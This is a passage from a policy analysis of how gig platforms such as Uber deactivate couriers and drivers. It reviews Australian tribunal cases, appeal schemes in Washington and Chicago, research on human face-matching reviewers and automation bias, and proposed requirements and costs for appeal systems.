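Hotak had told passengers to stop using drugs in his car. He said they assaulted him, while one passenger said Hotak had threatened them with a baseball bat. He called the emergency number immediately and reported the incident to the police. Uber closed his account in April 2025 and reopened it on 19 May, just before its response to his claim was due. It conceded that it couldn't show the removal was fair, but argued that the Commission had nothing left to order. The Full Bench disagreed and ordered both reactivation and lost pay. Without such orders, a platform could remove someone for months, reopen the account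 shortly before the hearing and owe nothing.

The Commission calculates lost pay by taking the worker's average weekly earnings before the removal and subtracting what they earned from replacement work and saved on expenses such as fuel. Suppose a courier averaged $900 a week, lost 25 weeks, earned $250 a week from replacement work and saved $150 a week on fuel. The platform would owe 25 × ($900 − $250 − $150), or $12,500. The Commission doesn't subtract earnings from a second job that the courier would have kept anyway.

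Khan's loss ran for about 25 weeks, from his removal on 29 July 2025 to the deadline for reopening his account. This excludes the nine days before his removal, when Uber had already suspended him. Sloan also required Uber to treat him as having worked continuously. Otherwise, he would have had no protection against being removed again during his first six months back.

### How many Australian claims succeed

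The Fair Work Commission's regular statistics don't show how often appeals against deactivation succeed. Its *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* gives detailed figures for employees' dismissals but none for deactivations.

Case numbers give a rough idea of how many applications there are. According to the Fair Work Commission, Khan's application on 1 August 2025 was number 185 of that year, and Uber Eats courier Tanzeel Ur Rehman's, on 30 December, was number 384. If the Commission numbers applications in order, it received around 380 in the first ten months. The number of workers is a little lower, because some, like Hotak, filed twice.

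Most cases probably never reach a decision. Uber didn't contest the fairness of Rehman's removal and reopened his account in February 2026, leaving only his lost pay in dispute. TWU (2025) reports that by September 2025 the union had pushed platforms to reactivate dozens of workers without taking a case to the Commission, but doesn't give the number who got their accounts back. If platforms give up early on the cases they expect to lose, published rulings understate how often workers get their accounts back.

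Employees' success rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. In the last quarter of 2025, the Commission found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair, so employees won 66% of the cases decided on fairness. But another 4,030 cases ended without a decision, through settlement or withdrawal, so those 33 wins were fewer than 1% of the cases that ended. Neither figure counts settlements as wins, although most employees who get anything get it through a settlement.

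### Washington State's appeals panel

Washington State gives drivers a representative from the start. A 2022 law created a driver resource centre, run by the Teamsters-affiliated Drivers Union and funded by a small charge on each trip. Drivers cut off by Uber or Lyft can ask the centre to take up their case. The company must then explain its decision and hand over the information behind it, with confidential details removed.

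The centre and the company first try to resolve the dispute informally, normally within 30 days. If they can't, a panel that includes a neutral person chosen by both sides decides whether the company had just cause. The panel's decision is binding and can include back pay. The law excludes removals over certain accusations, including assault, harassment and deliberate fraud, so a driver wrongly accused of fraud may be unable to use this process to contest the accusation.

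Seattle ran a similar scheme for ride-hailing drivers from 2021, and the same union operated its Driver Resolution Center. The union reported that about 80% of the drivers it represented got their accounts back. Its representatives could see which cases were strong, and drivers who knew they were guilty had less reason to call. The union also had an interest in publishing a high figure. Even so, an outside representative should not have been able to change most of the results if the company had reviewed these cases properly.

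### Chicago's figures and the drivers who went on television

Chicago is one of the few places with official data on deactivations, because it requires ride-hailing companies to register them with the city. In *Uber deactivation blunder*, Knowles and Green (2026) reviewed all the registered deactivations for the television station ABC7. The share based on alleged use of fraudulent information or documents rose from just under 20% in 2024 to almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% in the first months of 2026.

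Fraud may have increased, perhaps because AI makes fake documents easier to produce, or companies may have become stricter. Because the figures are shares, they would also rise if companies removed fewer people for other reasons. The city's data doesn't separate correct accusations from mistaken ones.

Aiesha Knowles was one of the people Uber removed by mistake. She sent the company a temporary driving licence she had downloaded from a state website, and Uber removed her for using a fake document. She phoned about eight times, appealed and lost. Uber wouldn't let her show the licence in person. Days after the station asked about her, the company reopened her account and paid her estimated lost earnings for three months. It said that a person, not AI, had made the mistake.

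More drivers then contacted the station. ABC7 Chicago reported in June that Moises Butron's new licence had left out his middle initial and that Valorie Maloney's carried her married name. Uber had treated both differences as fraud, but reinstated the two drivers after looking at their documents again. It also reinstated most of the other drivers whose cases the station sent to it.

Only drivers who were confident enough to go on television came forward, and the station chose which cases to send, so one would expect a high success rate even if Uber rarely made mistakes. The details of the cases are more informative than the rate. Married names and missing initials are common, so the same error has probably affected drivers who never contacted a journalist. Uber had already reviewed these cases, and Knowles had appealed, but nobody had noticed the mistake.

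A company can reinstate someone without admitting an error. Joe Covington had been trying to return to Uber since 2022. Uber let him back because it had removed him under an old policy, but it still said that his vehicle inspection document contained altered dates, which he denied.

### What drivers say in surveys

Surveys can include people who never appealed. The Texas survey in Human Rights Watch's 2025 report had only 127 respondents, 40 of whom had been deactivated. Nearly half of those 40 said the company later cleared them. They make up about 15% of all respondents, but with so few people the true share could easily be several points higher or lower. Workers with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, while people who left for good after losing an account are harder to find.

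In 2023 Rideshare Drivers United and the Asian Law Caucus, a legal aid organisation, published a survey of 810 California drivers. About two-thirds said they had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently. Rideshare Drivers United campaigns on deactivation, so the survey probably reached many drivers with bad experiences. The result also depends on what each driver counted as a deactivation, and the causes can range from an expired insurance card to an accusation of assault.

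These surveys are good evidence that losing access is common among the drivers they reached, but much weaker evidence that the decisions were wrong. Few people who cheated would say so, and some honest drivers may never have learned what the company thought they had done.

### What a reversal rate shows

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned. Take an invented platform that removes 1,000 people. Only 100 appeal, and an outside panel reverses 80 of those decisions, so the reversal rate is 80%. Assume for now that the panel is always right. The overall error rate still depends on the 900 people who didn't appeal:

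| Wrongly removed among the 900 | Wrongly removed in total | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8% |
| 90 | 170 | 17% |
| 450 | 530 | 53% |

The top row assumes that everyone with a good case appealed, which is unlikely because some people don't know how, miss a 21-day deadline or find other work. But innocent people are probably more willing to appeal than guilty ones, so the 80% probably doesn't apply to everyone who was removed. The panel did establish that the company's own review failed to correct at least 80 wrongful removals.

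Real panels aren't always right, and they often decide something other than whether the accusation was true. The Commission reinstated Khan although it thought one complaint was probably true, and it upheld the speeding driver's claim because Uber hadn't proved its case. Anwar could have lost even if the complaints were false. It would therefore help to publish whether each reversal was made because the licence was genuine, because the company broke the rules, or because nobody could prove the accusation true or false, since only the first confirms a mistake about the facts.

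Changes in the reversal rate are also ambiguous. The rate falls if a company starts correcting obvious errors before they reach the panel, because the remaining cases are harder. It also falls if the company starts withholding evidence that drivers need to win. Tracking how many people appeal, and how many get their accounts back at any stage, makes it easier to distinguish these two causes.

### What random audits would add

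To estimate the overall error rate, an independent auditor should re-examine a random sample of all deactivations, whether or not the worker appealed. If the auditor checked 200 of the 1,000 cases above and found 30 wrong, the estimate would be 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points. That would rule out the top and bottom rows of the table. At two hours a case, the audit would take 400 hours, or ten weeks' work for one person.

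The auditors shouldn't see the company's conclusion until they have reached their own, because it might influence them. They should also contact the worker. Butron's file contained a licence that didn't match the old one, and learning why might have required talking to him. Some workers won't reply, and some disputes come down to one person's word against another's, so the auditors need to be able to record that they can't tell whether a removal was right. If 40 of the 200 cases ended that way, the error rate should be reported as a range, from 15% if all 40 removals were right to 35% if all were wrong.

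A city could ask for separate samples of document, face-check, rating and safety cases, since an average could hide a very high error rate in one of them. It should also sample accounts that the company flagged but left open. A company can reduce wrongful removals by removing fewer people, and the second sample would show whether it did so by keeping dangerous drivers at work.

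## What human reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers can correct many of the software's mistakes, but they add some of their own, and they have more trouble catching its errors once they have seen its answer. In experiments, even trained passport officers often judged two photos of the same person to be of different people. Europe's Platform Work Directive and Australia's Deactivation Code both require a human to decide, so a courier's protection depends heavily on what that human can see and do.

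### Passport officers and unfamiliar faces

People recognise their friends so easily that they tend to overestimate how well they can compare strangers. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. Students walked up to the officers' desks, and the officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on their laptop showed that student or a similar-looking one. They wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. The photos were only days old, and the researchers had few lookalikes to choose from, so real cases should be harder.

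A later test was closer to a courier's selfie check. Two years later, 21 of the students sent in a new picture from a phone or webcam, and the researchers paired it with an older photo. 27 officers and 38 other students judged the pairs without a time limit. They wrongly rejected 29.1% of the pairs that showed the same person and correctly rejected 89.4% of the pairs that showed different people. The officers took much longer than the students but were no more accurate overall.

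Such reviewers could still help a lot. Take again the invented case of 10,000 selfie checks in which the software flags about 50 genuine workers and 95 impostors. If people with the error rates from Sydney reviewed every flag, the results would be:

| | Genuine workers still blocked | Impostors let back in |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 |
| Reviewers as accurate as in the live test | 3 | 13 |
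| Reviewers as accurate as in the photo test | 14 | 10 |

The real benefit is probably smaller, because the photos that software rejects are harder to match than average. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that people and face software tend to fail on the same pairs of photos. A dark, blurry selfie is difficult for both. If reviewers rejected half of the 50 genuine workers the software had flagged, 25 would stay blocked. That is still much better than 50, but the platform could now tell those 25 that a person had confirmed the mismatch.

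Uber relied on a majority of three reviewers in Manjang's case. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 29% of genuine pairs, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority would wrongly reject about 20%. But reviewers tend to fail on the same pairs. When most people misjudge a pair, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single reviewer.

People do much worse when they have to pick the right face from a list of candidates that software has found in a large collection. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that people made mistakes on about half of such lists. Passport officers who checked 60 lists a day did no better than untrained students. So where the law still allows a platform to search its stored faces for banned workers, it can't count on its staff to notice when the software has picked an innocent person.

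### Training and selecting reviewers

A platform accused of using poor reviewers will probably offer to train them. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested four courses that police, passport and other agencies use. Trainees compared pairs of faces before and after the course, as did control groups who took other training. Two one-hour courses and a half-day course made no difference to accuracy, but 93% of the people on the half-day course believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains on some tests and none on others.

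In Sydney, too, White and colleagues found no link between officers' accuracy and their years in the job, although some had served for more than twenty. They suggest that officers rarely find out whether they were right, and so have little chance to learn.

Choosing the right people works better. Some officers scored 100% and others below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%, and other studies have found that such differences persist when people retake a test. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that both groups outperform the general population. Forensic examiners usually have long training, while super-recognisers rely on natural ability. According to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, examiners work slowly and favour neither answer, while super-recognisers decide fast and lean towards "same person". Super-recognisers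 might suit a platform that has to answer a locked-out courier within minutes, though they might also let in more lookalikes. A platform could give applicants for reviewer jobs a face-matching test and hire those who score highest, which would probably cost less than training everybody.

### Faces from another ethnic group

Manjang's lawyers argued that human checks could also put Black couriers at a disadvantage. Psychologists have long found that people are better at telling apart faces from their own ethnic group. In *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022) asked 70 Asian and 70 White participants whether pairs of Asian, Black and White faces showed the same person. When both pictures showed the same Asian person, Asian participants recognised the match 68% of the time and White participants 58%. That ten-point gap is large if a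 missed match means someone is wrongly rejected and loses income.

The gap for White faces ran the other way, but it was smaller, at 74% to 69%, and could have been chance. White participants matched 69% of the same-person pairs of Black faces, compared with 74% for White faces. The pairs of Black faces may have been harder, though, and the study had no Black participants whose scores could show whether they were. The study supports the general argument that Manjang's lawyers made, but it does not show how large the effect would be for a Black courier.

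Asian participants who had lived longer in Britain showed a smaller gap, which suggests that familiarity matters. If so, where a platform's reviewers live and whose faces they see every day would be relevant. Given these findings, it was sensible for Manjang's lawyers to ask Uber about its reviewers' ethnic backgrounds. A mixed panel would help less than one might hope, however, because Wang and colleagues found that White and Asian participants largely got the same pairs wrong.

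### Seeing the software's verdict first

Reviewers at a platform usually know that the software has rejected a face, because that is why they are shown the picture. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how this kind of knowledge affects people's judgments. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other.

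| Label | Genuine pairs accepted | Pairs of strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The "same" and "different" labels changed how much similarity people required before they accepted two faces as a match. They didn't make people worse at seeing differences between faces, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A genuine courier's chance of being accepted was six percentage points lower with a "different" label than with a "same" label. This bias is real, but it is a smaller problem than the 30% of genuine pairs that people rejected without any label.

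Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than a computer's. An agent who handles an appeal should therefore reach a view before seeing what the previous agent decided.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American participants 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants judged whether each pair matched, then saw the software's answer and could change their own. The researchers had truthfully told them that the software was right 92.3% of the time.

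With the system's help, participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. They caught few of the system's errors. They would have been more accurate if they had copied its answer every time, but then they would have caught none. In about 18% of the cases where the system was wrong, a participant who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Participants who had been guessing switched most often. These figures are rough because the system made only six errors.

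Mueller and colleagues used software that made no mistakes on the study's photos, and told participants it was over 99.9% accurate on similar ones. No participant matched its score. Reviewers therefore err by trusting software too little as well as too much, and a company can't fix both problems just by telling them to change how much they trust it.

### Automation bias and selective overriding

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Another failing is selective overriding, in which people follow the machine when it agrees with what they already think and overrule it when it doesn't. For example, a reviewer who believes that most couriers cheat might approve every fraud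 flag and distrust every low-risk score.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 jobs, some with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one race. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a severely biased AI, they followed its preference about 90% of the time, HR Dive reports. Even people who rated the AI poorly shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

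The 90% figure overstates how readily people would follow a false accusation. The candidates were equally good, so nothing in any one file contradicted the AI, and the bias showed only across many choices. A courier's photo of a meal on a doorstep gives a reviewer specific evidence against a fraud flag. But a reviewer who sees one file at a time would also miss a pattern, such as software that flags Black couriers twice as often as others.

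Professionals followed an AI much less closely in a European Commission experiment. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. Some worked without AI, some with an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with an AI that favoured men and Germans.

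Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the biased one it became a preference for men, so human oversight did not cancel the AI's bias. But when the AI strongly favoured an applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Their own gender and nationality preferences influenced their choices as much with the AI as without it.

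Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with objectively correct answers. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. Half of the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a figure. This group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). People who liked AI missed more of its errors, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect.

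If a reviewer can uphold a deactivation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, more wrongful deactivations will stand. A platform could require the same written explanation for both decisions.

The kind of error mattered far more than the effort. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Similarly, a platform's reviewer will notice that a licence has expired. But the Chicago drivers whom Uber wrongly accused of fraud over a married name or a missing initial needed a reviewer who knew why two genuine documents can differ.

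Much of this evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did something close to their real work. But expertise doesn't always protect people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The researchers first built up the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions in a row. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

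Heart specialists did better in a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. About 6.5% of the AI's responses contained significant invented findings, but the cardiologists usually spotted these, and they made fewer errors overall with the AI's help. One invented finding was a feature that the scan report didn't mention, so a doctor could catch the error by reading the report. Grading a mammogram requires more judgment. If this explains the difference, reviewers should be most useful in disputes where they can check a claim against a record, such as whether a licence is genuine.

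### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Many laws allow a government to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green objects that lawmakers have assumed, without checking, that people can do this. If they can't, the rule makes things worse, because a flawed system looks safe and attracts less scrutiny while its errors continue. Green wants agencies to show evidence that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before they use it.

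Green's argument about governments also fits Article 22 of the GDPR rather well. A platform that puts a competent person in charge of the decision avoids the article's restrictions. If that person approves whatever the software suggests, the worker gains nothing and may lose the right to contest the decision. The Amsterdam appeal court refused to count a review it considered little more than symbolic, but drivers had to sue to get that ruling.

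Bad reviewers can still be better than none, which is one answer to Green. With the error rates from Sydney, they would clear most of the couriers whom the software wrongly rejected. This is a good reason to employ reviewers, but it does little to justify an end to examining the software, which is Green's main complaint. In most of these experiments, the reviewer also had only the same information as the software, whereas a courier who appeals can bring photos, messages or a witness.

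The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Walter (2023) argues that regulators should test whether this oversight prevents harm, and that nobody should rely on it where it fails, which is close to Green's remedy. A platform can easily test reviewers on face checks by giving them pairs of photos to which it knows the answer. Decisions about fairness are harder to test. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that showing a machine has unduly influenced someone requires knowing what the right decision was, and discrimination law often leaves that to context and a judge's intuition. For the same reason, it is harder to test how well reviewers judge a rude remark.

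### Quotas and queues at ID.me

Experiments rarely give reviewers a queue of thousands of people. ID.me, which checked the identities of Americans claiming unemployment benefits, grew from 50 employees to 1,500 during 2020, according to Biometric Update's *How far did ID.me stray in reacting to COVID identity verification contract*. Former employees told Business Insider that the company expected document reviewers to decide every 20 to 30 seconds and video agents to verify about 40 people a day. Team leaders showed staff a ranking of employees by the number of accounts or documents each had verified. An ID.me spokesperson disputed the employees' account.

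Corin Faife reported similar complaints for The Verge in February 2022. Many employees had left in late 2021, which left more work for the rest. Staff said quotas made it hard to keep pace and gave supervisors a reason not to deal properly with junior employees' complaints.

Neither article measures how many mistakes the quotas caused. Forty video calls in an eight-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each, which is enough to look at a passport and a face. The harm from video calls came more from the queue, which in some states lasted over four hours. Document reviewers had 20 to 30 seconds per decision, or 120 to 180 decisions an hour. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people without time pressure needed only five or six seconds to compare two faces. In their own experiment, participants helped by the software were nearly as accurate after two seconds (77.6%) as after ten (79.8%). A quota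 like ID.me's may therefore do little damage when the reviewer only has to compare two pictures, but it leaves no time to phone the worker, ask for a better photo or find out why a name has changed.

ID.me later created a team to review failed selfies and ID cards in real time, as PYMNTS's *ID.me Adds Humans to Its Automated Verification Services* reports. If the reviewer accepts the picture, the applicant continues with the automated process. The same arrangement would help a courier whose selfie failed because of bad light, provided a reviewer was on duty at the time.

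### Language models as reviewers

A platform could also give the appeal to a language model, which can read every message and trip record in seconds at any hour. In medicine, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that a model's verdicts on answers to patients' questions about surgery came close to physicians' verdicts. It also warns that models may favour their own output, that the wording of the task can change the verdict, and that two AI systems may make the same errors.

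Suppose fraud software flags our courier for fraud because her deliveries registered ten minutes late. A second model given the same GPS times and customer reports will probably agree, however capable it is, because nothing in the file mentions the basement where her phone lost its signal. The two models may also have learned the same false assumption from similar data, for instance that honest couriers seldom change phones. And if the file includes the first model's conclusion, the second may give it too much weight, as people do.

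Suppose the software has wrongly accused 100 couriers, and the reviewing model is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases. It would uphold about 5 of the accusations if its mistakes were independent of the first model's, but about 62 if both models shared the false assumption behind 60 of them. The company couldn't predict which from the reviewing model's 95% accuracy on ordinary cases, because the first model got all of these cases wrong.

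A human who reads the same file in 20 seconds has much the same problem. A model that asks the courier what happened, reads her answer and looks at her photos could well do better. Someone would still have to give the model the power to reopen the account, and under the Platform Work Directive a person would have to make any decision to keep her suspended.

### When review helps

Reviewers should judge the case before they see the software's verdict. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that people are worse at overruling a wrong label than at deciding with no label. But in Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants judged first and some still abandoned a correct answer after seeing the software's. It is safer to record the first judgment and investigate further if it differs from the software's. Hua and colleagues cite research in which combining independent verdicts from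 people and software worked better than either alone.

New evidence probably helps even more. In Sydney, reviewers wrongly rejected 6% of genuine matches when they compared a person in front of them with a recent photo, but 29% when they compared a phone picture with an older photo. The tests differed in other ways too, so better evidence doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a video call and a fresh profile photo should help a locked-out courier more than a second look at the selfie that failed. Reviewers need enough time to gather new evidence, perhaps ten minutes for a face check and several days for a disputed delivery.

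Reviewers also need authority that they feel free to use. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. An agent who can reopen accounts may still not do so if the company treats every reversal as a failure to stop fraud.

The same professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right, like the passport officers. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Reversals on appeal can provide some of this data, but only for workers who appeal. A platform could also slip cases with known answers into each reviewer's queue, including genuine couriers with bad photos, and tell reviewers the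 same day which ones they got wrong.

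## What an appeal system needs

No law now in force guarantees that a genuine courier who fails a selfie check can work again the next day. The EU's new directive has the strictest rules on who decides, Seattle's ordinance on evidence, and Australia's law on lost pay. None requires a quick video call, which would settle most cases of mistaken identity. On rough assumptions, such calls would cost a very large platform about a cent per selfie check.

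### Five laws side by side

The New York column covers Local Law 52, the ride-hailing law that a federal judge has blocked. The GDPR column includes the articles on access to data, response times and damages, because Article 22 is of little use without them.

| | GDPR Article 22 | EU directive | Seattle | New York (blocked) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | A person, unless an exception allows software | A person | The company | The company | Software can send the first notices, but a person must decide |
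| Notice | No set period | By the day the decision takes effect | 14 days, except for egregious misconduct | 14 days, except for egregious misconduct | A warning and a preliminary notice, with exceptions |
| Reasons | Main factors and their general weight, on request | In writing | The incidents, in writing | Just cause or a genuine economic reason | Enough detail for a reasonable person to understand |
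| Access to evidence | A copy of personal data, with limits | A contact person to discuss the facts; courts can order disclosure | The records the company relied on | The company would have to prove its case | Mainly through the tribunal |
| Time limits | One month to answer a request, or up to three in complex cases | Two weeks to answer a request for review | 90 days to appeal, normally 14 to answer | Claims could go back to 2019 | 21 days to apply to the tribunal |
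| Outside appeal | Regulator or court | National dispute body or court | City (mostly procedure until June 2027), court or arbitration | City department or court | Fair Work Commission |
| Lost pay | Damages if the company broke the GDPR | Compensation if correction is impossible or the platform broke the rules | Through the city or a court, for a violation | Untested | Yes, minus replacement earnings and saved costs |

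The notice periods in Seattle and New York, like Australia's warnings, let people answer an accusation while they are still earning.

### A failed selfie on Monday

Suppose an app blocks a genuine courier at noon on Monday because she no longer looks like her three-year-old profile photo.

In Amsterdam she has to rely on the GDPR, because the Netherlands missed the directive's deadline. She can ask for a person to look at the pictures, and the platform has a month to respond. The platform might argue that a block of a few days is too short to fall under Article 22, and Dutch courts have disagreed on this question.

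In Tallinn, where the directive's rules now apply, a person should review the worker's case before the app blocks her. That person may still make the wrong decision, as reviewers in the Sydney experiments often did. If she is wrongly blocked, she gets written reasons on Monday and can request a review that evening, but the platform has two weeks to reply and can keep her account closed in the meantime.

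A Seattle platform could call the lockout an account security issue, which may not count as a deactivation for the first 48 hours. If the worker appeals on Wednesday afternoon, the answer is normally due two weeks later, 16 days after the selfie.

In Sydney, she can apply to the Fair Work Commission if she has worked regularly for six months. The Commission could order the platform to make up her lost pay, but Zeeshan Khan's case took about half a year, and few people would go through that over three missed shifts.

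A platform in Amsterdam, Tallinn or Seattle could plausibly obey the law and still keep her off the app for two weeks over a question that a five-minute call would settle.

### Eight requirements

Each of these answers a failure in one or more of the cases.

1. Another way to prove identity. The driver in Hyderabad who had shaved his head needed someone to look at his papers, because another selfie would have shown the same head. Aiesha Knowles offered to show Uber her licence in person, and Uber refused. A platform should offer a video call within the hour. When the worker passes, it should also replace the old profile photo, or Tuesday's selfie will fail as well.

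2. Specific reasons, with the evidence. Uber gave Manjang three different reasons in less than 14 hours, and Khan defended his conduct on the wrong delivery because the agent wouldn't say which one the complaint concerned. After a failed selfie, the courier should receive the rejected picture and learn whether anything else counted against her, such as unusual logins.

3. A reviewer who can reverse the decision. The agents who answered Manjang couldn't see his facial verification records, and Uber's rules didn't let Umair Ayyub's reviewers consider his explanations. A reviewer needs the whole file, freedom to consider anything relevant, and the power to reopen the account.

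4. Deadlines with a consequence. Steve McDougall waited several months for Uber to reverse a fraud accusation. If the platform misses its deadline, the account should reopen automatically, except where the accusation involves physical danger or the worker hasn't taken up the offer of an identity check. The platform would then have a reason to hire enough reviewers.

5. An outside appeal, with someone to help. Drivers in Chicago got their accounts back only after a television station asked about them. In Australia, two drivers without lawyers failed to overturn Uber's 85% rating threshold before Ayyub won with a union and a barrister. Washington State pays for drivers' representatives through a small charge on each trip. Five cents a trip on an app with 100,000 trips a day would raise about $1.8 million a year, enough for 18 representatives at $100,000 each.

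6. Pay for wrongful blocks. Uber reopened Hotak's account shortly before its response to his claim was due, then argued that the tribunal had nothing left to order. Platforms should pay automatically, based on what the worker usually earns in the same hours. If software wrongly blocks couriers 12,500 times a year and each loses two hours at $20 an hour, the bill is $500,000. Some people might fail a check on purpose to collect the money, so the platform could refuse to pay anyone who turns down a prompt video call.

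7. Published error and reversal rates, by group. Manjang never obtained the pass rates of Uber's checks. A platform should publish its match threshold, both error rates, and the numbers of blocks, appeals and reversals. Volunteers could supply the data on race. If 200 Black couriers each took 25 checks, a false non-match rate of 0.5% would produce about 25 wrongful rejections and a rate of 1% about 50. That is enough to notice a doubling, unless a few people with bad profile photos account for most of the failures.

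8. Correction of the system after repeated errors. Uber accused one Chicago driver of fraud over a missing middle initial and another over a married name. After the first reversal of this kind, a platform should search for everyone it removed for the same reason and reopen their accounts, whether or not they appealed. It should also erase the mistake from the worker's record. In Manjang's case, a selfie that people had probably rejected by mistake helped trigger an automatic removal nearly five months later.

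For face checks, the first and sixth requirements would probably do the most good. A quick call would end most wrongful blocks before anyone needed to appeal, and having to pay for the remaining ones would make the platform care about them. Someone accused of fraud depends much more on the evidence and the outside appeal, because proving their identity doesn't explain why a delivery was late.

### What to tell people accused of fraud

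Uber told the Dutch courts, and now says in New York, that giving detailed reasons for its decisions would help cheats evade its systems. The risk is real, but its size depends on what the platform discloses.

Showing an impostor the rejected selfie reveals almost nothing, since he took it. Disclosing the similarity score is more dangerous, because he could edit a picture repeatedly and use the score to see which changes helped. The platform can withhold the score and limit the number of attempts.

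An honest courier suspected of sharing her account needs to know the time, rough location and phone model of each disputed login. She might then remember that she was visiting her sister, or realise that someone has stolen her password. She doesn't need to know that four such logins and one failed selfie close an account, as they did under Uber's McFly rule.

Some cheats would still learn from this. A man who rents out his account and learns that he was caught through logins from two towns may next rent to someone nearby, and Uber would catch fewer people like him. He could learn more by sacrificing several accounts and comparing the explanations, although that is expensive where each account requires a licence and a background check. These losses seem worth accepting, because an honest courier cannot answer an accusation without the details. Where the details would expose the detection method,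 a licensed representative could see them in confidence, much as Stewart proposes for testing high-stakes decisions.

### Limits on urgent blocks

Some blocks can't wait for a hearing, but an exception for them gives platforms a reason to treat everything as urgent. A law could prevent this by listing the urgent cases and limiting how long each block can last. These limits are a proposal:

| Reason for the block | Can software block first? | A person looks at the case | Time limit for a decision |
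|---|---|---|---|
| Failed selfie or signs of a stolen account | Yes | Within 1 hour | 4 hours from when the worker is available for a call |
| Alleged violence, harassment or drunk driving | Yes | Within 1 hour | 14 days, with weekly checks on progress |
| Suspected fraud over money | No | Before any block | 14 days |
| Low ratings or late deliveries | No | Before any block | 14 days, while the worker keeps working |

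In the EU, a person would probably have to approve even the first two kinds of block, and a reviewer on duty could do this within minutes.

The third row will be the most controversial, because a driver who bills passengers for cleaning up messes that never happened could keep doing so until someone reviews the case. But the platform can withhold the disputed fees until then and still let the driver work.

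A platform could also get round the limits by imposing a new block whenever the old one expires, so the same evidence shouldn't justify a second block. A courier who fails a selfie check while carrying an order should be able to finish that delivery, since an impostor would be at most minutes from the customer's door whether or not the platform blocked the account.

These limits would sometimes put a dangerous person back on the road after 14 days, because the platform couldn't prove what happened. That problem depends on the standard of proof, so faster review doesn't solve it.

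### What review would cost

A platform with 1.5 million couriers who each work 250 days a year would run about a million selfie checks a day if it checked each courier once per working day. If software flags 0.5% of the checks, reviewers have 5,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, these take about 417 hours, which is a day's work for 60 people who each spend seven hours reviewing. The platform would have to employ at least 84 reviewers, since it runs every day and they work five days a week.

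At thirty seconds a case, six reviewers a day would do, but they would have no time to call the courier.

If a reviewer costs $25 an hour, the five-minute version costs about $10,400 a day and the thirty-second version about $1,040. Suppose that half of the flagged people are genuine, and borrow the error rates from the Sydney experiments:

| | Thirty seconds, photos only | Five minutes, with a video call |
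|---|---|---|
| Reviewers needed each day | 6 | 60 |
| Cost per day | about $1,040 | about $10,400 |
| Genuine couriers still blocked, of 2,500 | 725 (29%) | 150 (6%) |

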